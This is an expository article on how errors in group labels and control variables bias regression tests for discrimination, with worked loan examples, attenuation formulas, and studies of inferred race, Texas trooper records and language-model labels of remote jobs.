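# Measurement error in protected attributes and in the controls of discrimination regressions

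## Regression tests for discrimination and the errors in their variables

A discrimination regression is a statistical test of whether members of two groups who have the same relevant characteristics get the same outcome. Economists run these regressions on pay, expert witnesses present them in employment cases, and regulators use them to examine lending and, more recently, insurance. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) counts hundreds of studies that use this method, in fields as different as policing and medicine.

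A regression test for discrimination requires data on who belongs to which group and on how people differ in ways that legitimately affect the outcome. Both kinds of data are usually imperfect. A car lender may have only a surname and an address from which to guess a borrower's race, and a survey may show how long ago a worker left school but not how many years she has worked since. Errors like these can bias the estimated gap in a particular direction, and a larger sample does not remove this bias. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the value it converges to under measurement error, which may differ from the true value.

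### The equation and the two gaps

In its simplest form the regression is

y = a·z + b·x + error

Here y is the outcome, such as the logarithm of a worker's hourly wage, or a loan decision coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The protected attribute, z, is coded 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law or a fairness standard forbids unequal treatment. The variable x is a control, which the analyst includes to hold constant a legitimate difference, such as education or credit history. Real regressions have many controls and a constant term, but one control is enough for illustration.

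The coefficient b is the change in the predicted outcome when x rises by one unit. The coefficient a, which is the one that matters for discrimination, is the difference in predicted outcome between a member of B and a member of A who have the same x. This difference is called the adjusted gap. The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, with no controls.

The adjusted gap can be larger than the raw one. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) analyzes the wages of 5,150 never-married American workers surveyed in 2015. The women earned about 3.8% less per hour than the men. After controls for education, experience, region, occupation and industry, the gap grew to about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 10%. The women in this sample were better educated (17.5% held an advanced degree, against 10.7% of the men), so the regression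 predicted higher pay for them based on their characteristics alone.

Least squares, the usual way of fitting the equation, gives the same estimate of a as predicting y and z separately from x and then regressing the leftover part of y on the leftover part of z. Only the part of group membership that the controls cannot predict contributes to the estimate.

Using a single number a also means assuming that the gap is the same at every level of x. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, define the gap without that assumption. For each woman in the data, they subtract the expected wage of men with her career history from the expected wage of women with that history, then average the differences over all the women. They call this average the unexplained wage gap. It is the same idea as the adjusted gap and depends just as much on what the analyst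 knows about people's histories.

Whether a regression reveals discrimination depends on its controls, and an analyst can include too many or too few. Jung and colleagues illustrate the first mistake with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Controlling for diplomas would have shrunk the estimated racial gap, because the diploma requirement was itself the practice in dispute. Following the legal scholar Ian Ayres, Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias. The bias from the opposite mistake, leaving out a variable that legitimately matters, has a simple formula.

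### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose x belongs in the regression but the data do not contain it, so the analyst regresses y on z alone. The coefficient on z then equals the true coefficient plus a second term, which is the effect of x on the outcome multiplied by the difference between the groups in x. In symbols,

a(short) = a + b·d

where a(short) is the coefficient from the regression without x, and d is the coefficient on z when x itself is regressed on z. With two groups and no other controls, d is simply the average of x in group B minus its average in group A. Statisticians know the result as Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, and econometricians as the omitted-variable bias formula, as *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes. If the regression already has other controls, d becomes the difference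 in x that remains between the groups after adjusting for them, a version that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets out.

In the wage figures above, for instance, the raw gap of −0.038 in log wages is the coefficient from a regression with no controls. Up to rounding, it equals the adjusted gap of −0.070 plus the 0.031 advantage that the women's characteristics predict.

In lending, the second term often has the other sign. Jung and colleagues describe loan officers who consider an applicant's payment history, which the data do not record. Suppose the officers treat both groups identically, so that a = 0, and each late payment lowers the chance of approval by 5 percentage points. If members of B have on average one more late payment than members of A, then b = −5 and d = 1, and the regression without payment history shows a gap of 5 points even though there is no unequal treatment.

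The second term vanishes only if x has no effect on the outcome or if the groups do not differ in it. Jung and colleagues consider omitted-variable bias the norm in such studies, because no one can measure everything a decision-maker considers and most unmeasured variables are at least weakly related to group membership. Vafa and colleagues derive a more general version for the case where an analyst replaces a full career history with a summary. The bias then depends only on the details the summary leaves out that are related to both pay and gender.

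When a control x is measured with noise, the regression holds constant only the part of x that the measure captures. The rest biases the coefficient on z as an omitted variable would.

### Constructs, measures and kinds of error

The analyst wants to hold constant a construct, such as productivity or creditworthiness, but the data contain only a measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches between the two. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, which cannot be observed directly, so analysts may use income as a proxy. Income can itself be mismeasured. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Britain's Universal Credit benefit, whose software could count two monthly salaries as one month's income if both paydays fell within the same assessment period.

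Some proxies reflect the discrimination under study. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers a hiring tool that measures employee quality by past salary. If women and minority workers were underpaid in the past, the tool rates them as worse employees.

The protected attribute is also a construct, and which construct the analyst needs depends on the question. An analyst studying whether an employer treats applicants differently by race needs race as the employer perceives it, which may not match how the applicant identifies. The group label is the recorded or inferred value, and it can mismeasure both perceived and self-identified race.

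In the simplest kind of error, called classical error, the measure equals the true value plus random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value and to everything else in the regression. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives laboratory readings of blood cholesterol as an example. A single reading may be above or below the person's usual level, with no tendency either way. The reliability of such a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true value. If true values have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8.

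Numerical error is not always classical. Jacobs and Wallach mention research on dating websites, where both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Treating that error as classical in a comparison of men and women would give the wrong answer, because the error differs by sex.

Misclassification is error in a categorical variable, where a person is recorded in the wrong category. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared race inferred from names and addresses with the self-reported race of North Carolina voters. Of 433,825 voters who had reported being Black, the method labelled 140,072 as white, nearly a third. Xin and colleagues point out that misclassification can never be classical error. Any error must be negative when a person's true z is 1 and positive when it is 0, so the error depends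 on the true value. Formulas derived for classical error therefore do not apply directly to group labels.

It also matters whether the error is related to the outcome. Error is nondifferential if it is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same true value. Otherwise it is differential. A clerk who mistypes the sex code on 2% of loan files at random, whether the loan was approved or refused, produces nondifferential error. The IARC chapter's example of differential error is a patient who searches memory for past exposures harder than a healthy person does, looking for an explanation of a disease, so the accuracy of the record depends on who fell ill. The condition for nondifferential error is stricter in a regression with controls, where the error must be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same true group and the same controls.

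The error in a label can be related to the outcome even when the label was fixed first. The IARC chapter calls differential error unlikely in studies that record exposure before anyone falls ill, but van Smeden and colleagues list a stronger form of this claim as a myth. People with a strong family history of a disease may remember that history better, and they are also more likely to get the disease, so the error is related to the outcome even though the interview came first. The warning also applies to labels inferred from addresses, because where people live is related to their income, and income affects whether they get loans.

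### Where group labels come from

Some labels are self-reported, as in the North Carolina voter file. Others record the judgment of an observer, such as an interviewer or an official. The rest are inferred from other data, most often by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which computes the probability of each race from a person's surname and address.

Lenders and insurers infer race because they often have no record of it. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars creditors from asking about race outside mortgage lending, where another law requires them to ask. Insurers face legal limits, reluctant customers and worries about how the information would be used, according to the actuarial research that Xin and colleagues cite. In 2024, New York's insurance regulator encouraged insurers to test for unfair outcomes but said it did not expect them to collect more data on protected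 groups to do so.

### A loan example

To illustrate the effect of such labels, suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 from group B and 8,000 from group A. It approves 60% of the B applicants and 70% of the A applicants, so the true raw gap is 10 percentage points.

The lender has not recorded group membership, so an auditor works from an inferred label. The label correctly identifies 75% of B members (a sensitivity of 75%) and wrongly marks 5% of A members as B (a specificity of 95%). The counts are as follows.

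| | Labelled B | Labelled A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly B | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Truly A | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

The label is right for 1,500 + 7,600 = 9,100 people, an accuracy of 91%. Accuracy is a poor guide when one group is much larger than the other. Labeling every applicant as A would be 80% accurate but would identify no members of B.

Using this label in place of z in a regression usually shrinks the group coefficient, making the estimated gap too small. Some people labelled B are really A and vice versa, so the labelled groups resemble each other more than the true groups do. A second bias comes from the controls. If the auditor adjusts for creditworthiness with a noisy score, the regression removes only part of the difference due to creditworthiness. This under-adjustment makes the gap look larger than it is when B applicants have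 weaker credit on average.

In that situation the two biases have opposite signs, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Under-adjustment can also shrink a gap. Among the never-married workers, the women had more schooling than the men, so noise in the schooling variable would tend to make the estimated pay gap too small, and errors in recording sex would usually shrink it further.

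## Why errors in the group variable shrink the estimated gap

Random errors in recording group membership make the groups in the data look more alike than they are. The resulting shrinkage in the estimated gap is easiest to derive when the protected attribute is a number, such as a skin-tone score. In several social surveys, interviewers rate each respondent's skin tone on the Massey–Martin scale, and two interviewers may score the same person differently. *Reliability Concerns in Measuring Respondent Skin Tone by Interviewer Observation* (Hannon and DeFina, 2016) was the first study to evaluate how well the scores agree, using the General Social Survey's 2010–2014 panel.

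### The classical result

Let z be a person's true skin tone, with higher numbers for darker skin, and let y be the logarithm of the person's wage. An economist wants the coefficient a in

y = a·z + error

but has only the interviewer's score w, which equals z plus classical error u. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of y and w (a measure of how far the two move together) divided by the variance of w. Because u is unrelated to everything else, it adds nothing to the covariance, which equals a times the variance of z. But it does add to the variance of w. In a large sample the estimated slope is therefore

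a · Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)) = a · reliability

Suppose wages fall by 2% for each point of true skin tone, and the recorded score has a reliability of 0.8 (a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1). A regression on the recorded score then shows a fall of 1.6% per point. If someone scores 5 points above average, part of that difference is probably noise, and the best linear guess of their true value is only 4 points above average. People with that score therefore earn about 8% less than average, which is 1.6% for each of the 5 recorded points.

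Estimates usually turn out smaller than expected, a pattern Hausman (2001) calls the "Iron Law of Econometrics" in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*. He cites a review by David Card in which measurement error often lowered the estimated wage return to schooling by 25% to 33%.

Researchers often rescale an index that has no natural unit so that its standard deviation is 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that the slope is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability rather than by the reliability itself. In the example, true skin tone has a standard deviation of 2 points, so a difference of one standard deviation lowers wages by 4%. The recorded score has a standard deviation of about 2.24 points, so at 1.6% per point the estimated fall is about 3.6%. The factor is 0.89 instead of 0.8 because one standard deviation of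 the noisy score covers more points.

### Noise in the outcome

Random noise in the outcome does not shrink the slope. If workers misremember their wages by random amounts, the recorded outcome is y plus noise unrelated to w. This noise leaves both the covariance of the outcome with w and the variance of w unchanged, and it becomes part of the regression's error term. The estimate is less precise but still correct on average. Hausman explains this, as do Angrist and Krueger (1999) in *Empirical Strategies in Labor Economics*.

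Noise in the outcome leaves the estimated gap unbiased only if it is unrelated to group membership. Angrist and Krueger give the general rule that the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the outcome's error on the explanatory variables. If men overstated their wages by 3% on average and women reported theirs accurately, the estimated pay gap would be 3 percentage points too wide.

Yes-or-no outcomes are another exception. Suppose a lender's file records 2% of refusals as approvals and 3% of approvals as refusals, whatever the applicant's group. A group with a true approval rate of p then has a recorded rate of 0.02 + 0.95p. True rates of 60% and 70% become 59% and 68.5%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 9.5. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* credits a 1998 paper by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton with the general result that estimated effects shrink in proportion to the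 sum of the two error rates when the errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables. Hausman reports simulations using logit and probit models, the usual alternatives to least squares for such outcomes, in which misclassifying as little as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias even in large samples.

### Adding accurate controls

Controls usually make the shrinkage worse, even when they contain no errors themselves. To see why, recall that least squares uses only the part of the group variable that the controls cannot predict. Set the variance of the noisy score to 1. A share equal to the reliability comes from true skin tone, and the rest is noise. Now add controls that predict a share R² of the score's variance. They cannot predict the noise, which is random, so everything they remove comes from the true part. What remains has a total variance of 1 − R², of which reliability − R² is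 true variation. The attenuation factor becomes

(reliability − R²) / (1 − R²)

With a reliability of 0.8 and controls that predict half of the variance, the factor is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. It rises to 0.75 if the R² is 0.2 and falls to 0.33 if the R² is 0.7. Jerzak and Jessee state the same result in terms of the variance of the true score that remains after adjusting for the controls. They note that the factor equals the original reliability only if the true score is unrelated to the controls.

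An analyst who overlooks measurement error can misread a shrinking gap as evidence that the controls explain it. Suppose region of birth and parents' ancestry predict half the variance in skin-tone scores but have no effect on wages among people with the same true skin tone. The true slope is then −2% per point with or without these controls, but the estimated slope is −1.6% without them and −1.2% with them. The controls appear to explain a quarter of the skin-tone penalty, when they explain none of it. They also get nonzero coefficients, because they carry information about true skin tone that the noisy score misses.

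Comparing siblings has a similar effect. The design is appealing for studying skin tone because siblings share a family background, but for the same reason their true skin tones are similar. Angrist and Krueger explain that subtracting one sibling's value from the other's cancels much of the signal but not the errors. If siblings' true scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the interviewers' errors are independent, a reliability of 0.8 for individual scores falls to 0.67 for the difference between siblings.

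### A binary label

Most discrimination regressions use a label with two values, B or A. The error in such a label is never classical, because it depends on the true value. Haider and Stephens (2020) point out in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* that the error in a binary variable is negatively correlated with the true value. In the loan example, the label misses 25% of B applicants and wrongly marks 5% of A applicants as B, so the average error is −0.25 in group B and +0.05 in group A.

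The error is also related to other variables, which *Bounding the effects of measurement error in regressions involving dichotomous variables* (1988) identifies as a further difference from classical error. With the error rates above, the label would mark 68% of applicants as B in a neighborhood where 90% are B, and 8.5% in a neighborhood where 5% are. It undercounts B members in the first neighborhood and overcounts them in the second, so the error depends on the neighborhood even though the two error rates do not.

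The estimated gap still shrinks, as Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, showed. The derivation needs two quantities. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled B who truly belong to B, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people labelled A who truly belong to A. Assume the error is nondifferential, so that mislabelled people have the same average outcome as the rest of their true group. Then each labelled group's average is a mixture:

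average for label B = PPV · (average of B) + (1 − PPV) · (average of A)

average for label A = (1 − NPV) · (average of B) + NPV · (average of A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

estimated gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) · true gap

In the loan example, 1,500 of the 1,900 applicants labelled B truly belong to B, so the PPV is 78.9%. Of the 8,100 labelled A, 7,600 truly belong to A, so the NPV is 93.8%. The attenuation factor is 0.789 + 0.938 − 1, or about 0.73.

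Counting the approvals directly gives the same answer. The 1,900 applicants labelled B include 1,500 with an approval rate of 60% and 400 with a rate of 70%, for a total of 1,180 approvals, or 62.1%. The 8,100 labelled A include 500 with a rate of 60% and 7,600 with a rate of 70%, for a total of 5,620 approvals, or 69.4%. The estimated gap is therefore 7.3 points, although the true gap is 10 points.

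This factor follows the same rule as the reliability of a numerical score. Angrist and Krueger note that the attenuation factor is the slope from regressing the true variable on the recorded one, whether or not the error is classical, provided the measurement error is unrelated to the regression's error term. That slope is the reliability for a numerical score with classical error, and for a group label it is the share of true B members among people labelled B minus their share among people labelled A. In the example, the slope is 78.9% minus 6.2%, again about 0.73.

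The factor cannot exceed 1, so nondifferential error in a two-group label never enlarges the raw gap. It can reverse the gap's sign only if the label is worse than guessing. If the auditor assigned labels by coin toss, both labelled groups would contain the same share of B members and the estimated gap would be zero. Haider and Stephens give the usual condition for the correct sign, that the two error rates sum to less than 1. In the loan example they sum to 0.30. When this condition holds, the estimate is a lower limit on the size of the true gap. Bollinger (1996) developed bounds on the true value in *Bounding mean regressions when a binary regressor is mismeasured*.

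### Smaller minorities

The attenuation factor depends on the minority's share of applicants as well as on the label's error rates. In the table, the sensitivity stays at 75%, the specificity at 95% and the true gap at 10 points, and only B's share of applicants changes.

| Share of applicants in B | Accuracy of the label | PPV | NPV | Attenuation factor | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
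| 20% | 91.0% | 78.9% | 93.8% | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 93.0% | 62.5% | 97.2% | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 94.0% | 44.1% | 98.6% | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 94.6% | 23.4% | 99.5% | 0.23 | 2.3 |

In the last row, the label is right for nearly 95% of applicants, but the estimated gap is less than a quarter of the true gap. Only 2% of applicants belong to B, so if 5% of the others are wrongly labelled B, most of the labelled group are members of A. Accuracy rises down the table even as the estimated gap shrinks, because the label is right more often for A members, who make up a growing share of applicants. An auditor therefore can't infer from high accuracy that the estimated gap is close to the true one.

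Mislabelling also shrinks the estimated gap when B is large. With these error rates, the factor peaks at about 0.77 when B makes up a third of the applicants. It falls as B's share rises further, because B members mislabelled as A make up more of the group labelled A.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat 2026), a study of pay in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings, shows both problems in one dataset. A language model labelled each posting as remote or not. Remote work is not a protected attribute, but the arithmetic is the same. Farahat sorted the postings into ten groups by how likely they were to be labelled remote, and checked the labels against the employers' own entries. In the group where remote jobs were rarest, the model wrongly labelled only 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings as remote. But it labelled just 26 postings as remote in all, so 38% of its positive labels were wrong. In the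 group where remote jobs were most common, only 7% of the positive labels were wrong, but the model missed 743 remote jobs, which made up 26% of the postings it labelled non-remote. The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.60 in the first group and 0.67 in the second.

### Binary labels with controls

Accurate controls worsen the shrinkage for binary labels too. Suppose the auditor in the loan example divides the 10,000 applicants into two equal-sized credit tiers. Group B makes up 5% of the upper tier and 35% of the lower one, which is still 20% overall. Suppose also that the label has the same error rates in both tiers and that the tier has no effect on approval, so the true gap is 10 points with or without the control.

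The gap measured with the label is then 4.3 points in the upper tier and 7.7 points in the lower tier. Least squares averages the two, giving more weight to the tier where the label varies more. Here the lower tier gets 73% of the weight, and the adjusted gap is 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 without the control. The formula for classical error gives about 7.1 points. It understates the shrinkage because the label's error, unlike classical error, is related to the control.

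Errors in the group variable shrink the estimated gap more when the group is more strongly related to the controls. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), simulations with 5,000 machine-classified cases showed more bias when the misclassified variable was more strongly correlated with another variable in the regression. This matters for discrimination studies, where analysts choose controls such as credit history or occupation because the groups differ in them.

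If the true gap differs between tiers, the label also affects the estimate by changing how much weight each tier gets. The lower tier gets 73% of the weight in the adjusted gap when the label is used, but would get 83% with true group membership. The label-based estimate would therefore reflect the upper tier more than it should. Farahat measured an effect of this kind in the LinkedIn data. The label marked only 6.9% of postings as remote, when 13.4% were, and the resulting change in weights accounted for about 20% of the total error in the estimated pay difference.

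### More than two groups

With several groups, each labelled group can contain members of all the others. Xin and colleagues derive the general formula. In a regression with no other controls, the estimated average outcome for label j is, apart from sampling noise,

sum over all groups k of (share of people labelled j who truly belong to k) · (true average of group k)

With two groups, this gives the PPV and NPV formula above. With more groups, the majority usually affects the mixtures most, because even a low error rate puts many of its members under minority labels. In the North Carolina voter file that Xin and colleagues used, 82,036 of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, or 22%, had reported being white. This mixing pulls the estimate for Black voters toward the white average.

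Xin and colleagues prove that the overall spread of the estimated group averages must shrink under two conditions, neutrality and detailed balance. Neutrality requires each label to go to as many people as truly belong to that group. Detailed balance requires the errors between every pair of groups to be equal in number in both directions. For example, as many Black people must be labeled white as white people are labeled Black. Detailed balance implies neutrality, because equal swaps between every pair of groups leave each group's size unchanged.

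These conditions are stricter than necessary. When errors are nondifferential and there are no controls, each labelled group's estimate is an average of true group averages. Averaging within categories cannot increase the total variance across people, so the overall spread cannot grow, whether or not the errors balance. In the North Carolina file, about 70% more Black voters were labelled white than white voters were labelled Black, although Xin and colleagues describe these flows as comparatively balanced.

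The overall spread can shrink without every gap shrinking. Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants from group A, 1,000 from B and 1,000 from C, with approval rates of 70%, 68% and 50%. The label identifies all the A applicants correctly but swaps 200 B applicants with 200 C applicants, so both conditions hold.

| Group | True approval rate | Approval rate by label | True gap from A (points) | Estimated gap from A (points) |
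|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | – | – |
| B | 68% | 64.4% | 2 | 5.6 |
| C | 50% | 53.6% | 20 | 16.4 |

The gap for C shrinks, but the gap for B nearly triples, because a fifth of the applicants labelled B are really from C. If the true approval rate for B had been 70%, the same as for A, the label would still have shown a gap of 4 points. The rule for two groups, that nondifferential error can hide a raw gap but not create one, therefore fails for individual gaps when there are three or more groups. To judge how far to trust a particular estimate, an auditor needs to know which groups are mistaken for each other.

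Errors related to the outcome can also enlarge a gap, as they did for Black drivers in the insurance data that Xin and colleagues analyzed.

### Why a larger sample does not help

The attenuation factor depends on the share of each labelled group that truly belongs to it. Collecting more records with the same label narrows the confidence interval but does not change those shares. The next table shows the interval that the usual formula produces for a typical sample of each size in the loan example, where the true gap is 10 points and the estimate settles at 7.3.

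| Number of applications | Typical 95% confidence interval (points) | Chance that the interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.3 to 14.9 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 to 9.7 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 6.5 to 8.0 | practically zero |

With accurate labels, the chance would be about 95% in every row. The small sample is less misleading with this label because its interval is wide enough to include the true gap most of the time. A lender with 100,000 applications would report a precise estimate that is almost certainly wrong about the size of the gap.

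*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for variables that an algorithm produces. Mislabelling the group variable shifts the estimate, so the confidence intervals have the correct width but the wrong center, and the chance that they contain the true value can approach zero as the sample grows. The paper contrasts this with the standard problem of generated regressors, in which an analyst estimates a variable in a preliminary step and then uses it in a regression. That preliminary step makes the final estimate less precise without shifting it, so a wider interval is enough to correct for it.

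Farahat drew 200 samples from the LinkedIn postings, each as large as the full dataset, to check how often this happens. The interval based on the language model's label excluded the true coefficient every time. The estimate was 0.086 in log pay, compared with 0.150 using the employers' entries. Random mislabelling explains only part of that difference, because the remote jobs that the model missed paid more than the ones it identified.

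More data does help an auditor who only wants to know whether a gap exists. With two groups and nondifferential error, a true raw gap of zero produces an estimated gap of zero on average, so the usual significance test produces no more false positives than it should. But the errors make the test more likely to miss a real gap. In the loan example, an auditor using the label needs nearly twice as many applications as one with accurate records to have the same chance of detecting the gap.

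## Errors that depend on the outcome or on who records the group

Nondifferential error in a two-group label shrinks the raw gap because mislabelled people have, on average, the same outcomes as the rest of their true group. If their average outcomes differ from those of the rest of their true group, the estimated gap can be too small, too large or correct by coincidence.

### The loan example with differential error

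The counts are the same as in the loan example, in which the label misses 500 of the 2,000 B applicants and wrongly marks 400 of the 8,000 A applicants as B. The true approval rates are still 60% for B and 70% for A, a gap of 10 points.

Now suppose the lender approves 56% of the B applicants the label identifies and 72% of those it misses. This could happen if the label relies on addresses and tends to miss B applicants in richer neighborhoods. The 1,900 applicants labelled B then have 840 + 280 = 1,120 approvals, or 58.9%. The 8,100 labelled A have 360 + 5,320 = 5,680 approvals, or 70.1%. The estimated gap is 11.2 points, larger than the true gap.

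If approval rates are instead 62% for the B applicants the label identifies and 54% for those it misses, the estimated gap is only 5.3 points.

| Approval rate of B applicants labelled B | Approval rate of B applicants labelled A | Approval rate, all labelled B | Approval rate, all labelled A | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 62.1% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| 56% | 72% | 58.9% | 70.1% | 11.2 |
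| 62% | 54% | 63.7% | 69.0% | 5.3 |

The label's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, so an auditor who knew both rates exactly would still not know whether the estimate was too large or too small. Dividing the estimate by the attenuation factor of 0.73 recovers the true gap in the first row, but gives 15.4 points in the second and 7.3 in the third. The auditor would also need to know how the error rates vary with the outcome. In the second row, for example, the label identifies 70% of the approved B applicants and 82.5% of the refused ones.

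Let D be the approval rate of the B applicants whom the label misses minus the rate of those it identifies. If errors among A applicants are unrelated to approval, and both gaps are A's rate minus B's, then

estimated gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) · true gap + k · D

where k = sensitivity · (1 − NPV) + (1 − sensitivity) · PPV. Here k is about 0.24, so a D of 16 points adds 3.9 points to the estimate and a D of −8 subtracts 1.9. At about −30 the estimated gap would disappear.

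The second term does not depend on the true gap, so differential error can create a gap where none exists. If the lender approved 70% of both groups but D were still 16 points, the gap between the labeled groups would be 3.9 points. A larger sample would only make that false gap more statistically significant.

Errors among A applicants have a similar effect. If the approval rate is 10 points lower for A applicants wrongly labelled B than for other A applicants, the estimated gap grows by about 2.5 points.

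### Labels related to people's circumstances

Labels inferred from addresses are prone to this kind of error. Argyle and Barber (2023) found in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* that BISG most often mistakes minority voters for white in wealthy, highly educated areas. If people misclassified this way also get more loans, D is positive and the estimated gap is larger than it would be under random mislabelling.

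If the errors are related to approval only through neighborhood income, an accurate control for that income would make the errors nondifferential, and the adjusted gap would again be too small. A noisy control would leave some of the relationship between the errors and approval in place.

Self-identification can also vary with circumstances. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) reviews evidence that 6% of people gave different answers about race or Hispanic origin in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. In a long-running survey of young Americans, changes in self-reported race and in interviewer-assigned race were both associated with job loss, marriage and incarceration. In Brazil, changes in racial classification were associated with changes in wages. Critics respond that much of the change in the American survey occurred among people from mixed families.

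If people who prosper become more likely to call themselves white, or to look white to an interviewer, recorded race is partly a result of the outcome. Rademakers and van Hoorn (2024), in *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality*, warn that this biases estimated racial gaps upward. They recommend using race recorded in adolescence when this is a concern, because it precedes adult income.

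### Labels recorded by the agency under study

Officials often record the race of the people they stop, charge or investigate, and analysts then use those records to test the officials for bias. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) compares agency records with a measure based mostly on reports by the people themselves or their families. The two differed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates, largely because agencies poorly recorded the race or ethnicity of Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American people.

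Local errors can be much worse. ProPublica found that deputies in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had issued 167 tickets to drivers named Lopez over nearly six years without labelling any of them Hispanic. A regression using those labels could not show how deputies treated these drivers compared with white drivers.

Agencies may record the wrong group by mistake, but an official under scrutiny can also have a reason to do so deliberately. Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, studied this incentive among Texas highway troopers. Until late 2015, troopers recorded a driver's race using their own judgment. They knew that analysts could judge them by their hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. If troopers search Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, their hit rate for Hispanic drivers should be lower.

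A biased trooper could hide the bias by recording failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers. Changing the race after a successful search would defeat the purpose, since successful searches raise the Hispanic hit rate. It would also be riskier, because the case might reach a judge who would notice the error. Luh therefore reasoned that deliberate misrecording should be more common after failed searches, while honest mistakes, such as those due to poor light, should be equally common after failed and successful searches.

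Luh used drivers' names and home addresses to find likely errors. When a trooper had recorded another race, Luh reclassified the driver as Hispanic if the surname was at least 90% likely to be Hispanic and the driver lived in a heavily Hispanic ZIP code or a Spanish-speaking country. Troopers had recorded a different race in about 26% of the roughly 49,000 searches of drivers classified as Hispanic in this way. The mismatch was 2.3 percentage points more common when the search failed, after controls for county, time and type of vehicle.

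The hit rates show how the records affected the apparent gap between white and Hispanic drivers.

| | By recorded race | By Luh's estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| White drivers | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Hispanic drivers | 27.7% | 24.7% |
| Difference (points) | 10.4 | 15.5 |

The trooper records understated the difference by about a third because, as in the last row of the loan table, the mislabelled people had worse outcomes than the rest of their group.

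Deliberate misrecording probably explains only part of the rise in the recorded Hispanic hit rate from 24.7% to 27.7%. A mismatch rate 2.3 points higher after failed searches would raise the hit rate to only about 25.3%. The rest of the rise probably reflects differences that Luh's regression held constant. For example, troopers in some counties may have both misrecorded more drivers and found less contraband. The hit-rate comparison is biased whether or not the misrecording was deliberate, because the bias depends only on which drivers were mislabelled.

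A change in the recording rules provides further evidence about intent. In 2015, Brian Collister, a reporter at the television station KXAN, found that troopers were recording minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as white. He writes that the head of the state's public safety department told him, "You were right, and we were wrong." Within weeks the department required troopers to ask drivers their race. Luh divided troopers into four equal groups by how much more often they misrecorded the race of Hispanic drivers in failed searches than in successful ones. After the change, the recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers fell by 10 points in the group with the strongest pattern, relative to a group with almost no such pattern. When Luh used estimated race for the years before the change, the relative fall was only 3.5 points and was not statistically significant, which suggests that troopers changed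 their records more than their searches.

The ranking of individual troopers is noisy, however, because most had searched few Hispanic drivers. Some troopers were in the top group by chance, and their recorded hit rates would have moved back toward the average even without a new rule. Luh's estimates of race are also imperfect. Hispanic origin is officially an ethnicity, so a driver may be both Hispanic and white, and a mismatch between recorded and estimated race is not always an error.

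### Perceived and self-identified race

A test of differential treatment needs to measure race as the decision-maker perceives it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) distinguishes this socially perceived race from any objective classification, and notes that people can use racial categories even if no objective classification is valid. Self-reported race can therefore be a noisy measure of perceived race, even if everyone reports it accurately.

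Suppose a loan officer approves 70% of the applicants she perceives as A and 60% of those she perceives as B, with no other differences between them. She perceives as B 75% of self-identified B applicants and 5% of self-identified A applicants. The approval rates by self-identified group are then 62.5% for B and 69.5% for A. This 7-point gap correctly measures the difference in outcomes between the self-identified groups, but it understates the effect of the officer's perception on an applicant's chances, which was 10 points.

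Rose cites a study of the first names Bria and Tamika. According to birth records, about 80% of people with each name are Black, but fewer than 30% of survey respondents associated Bria with being Black, compared with nearly 90% for Tamika. An employer reading résumés might treat the two names very differently, but a regression on recorded race would count most women with either name as Black.

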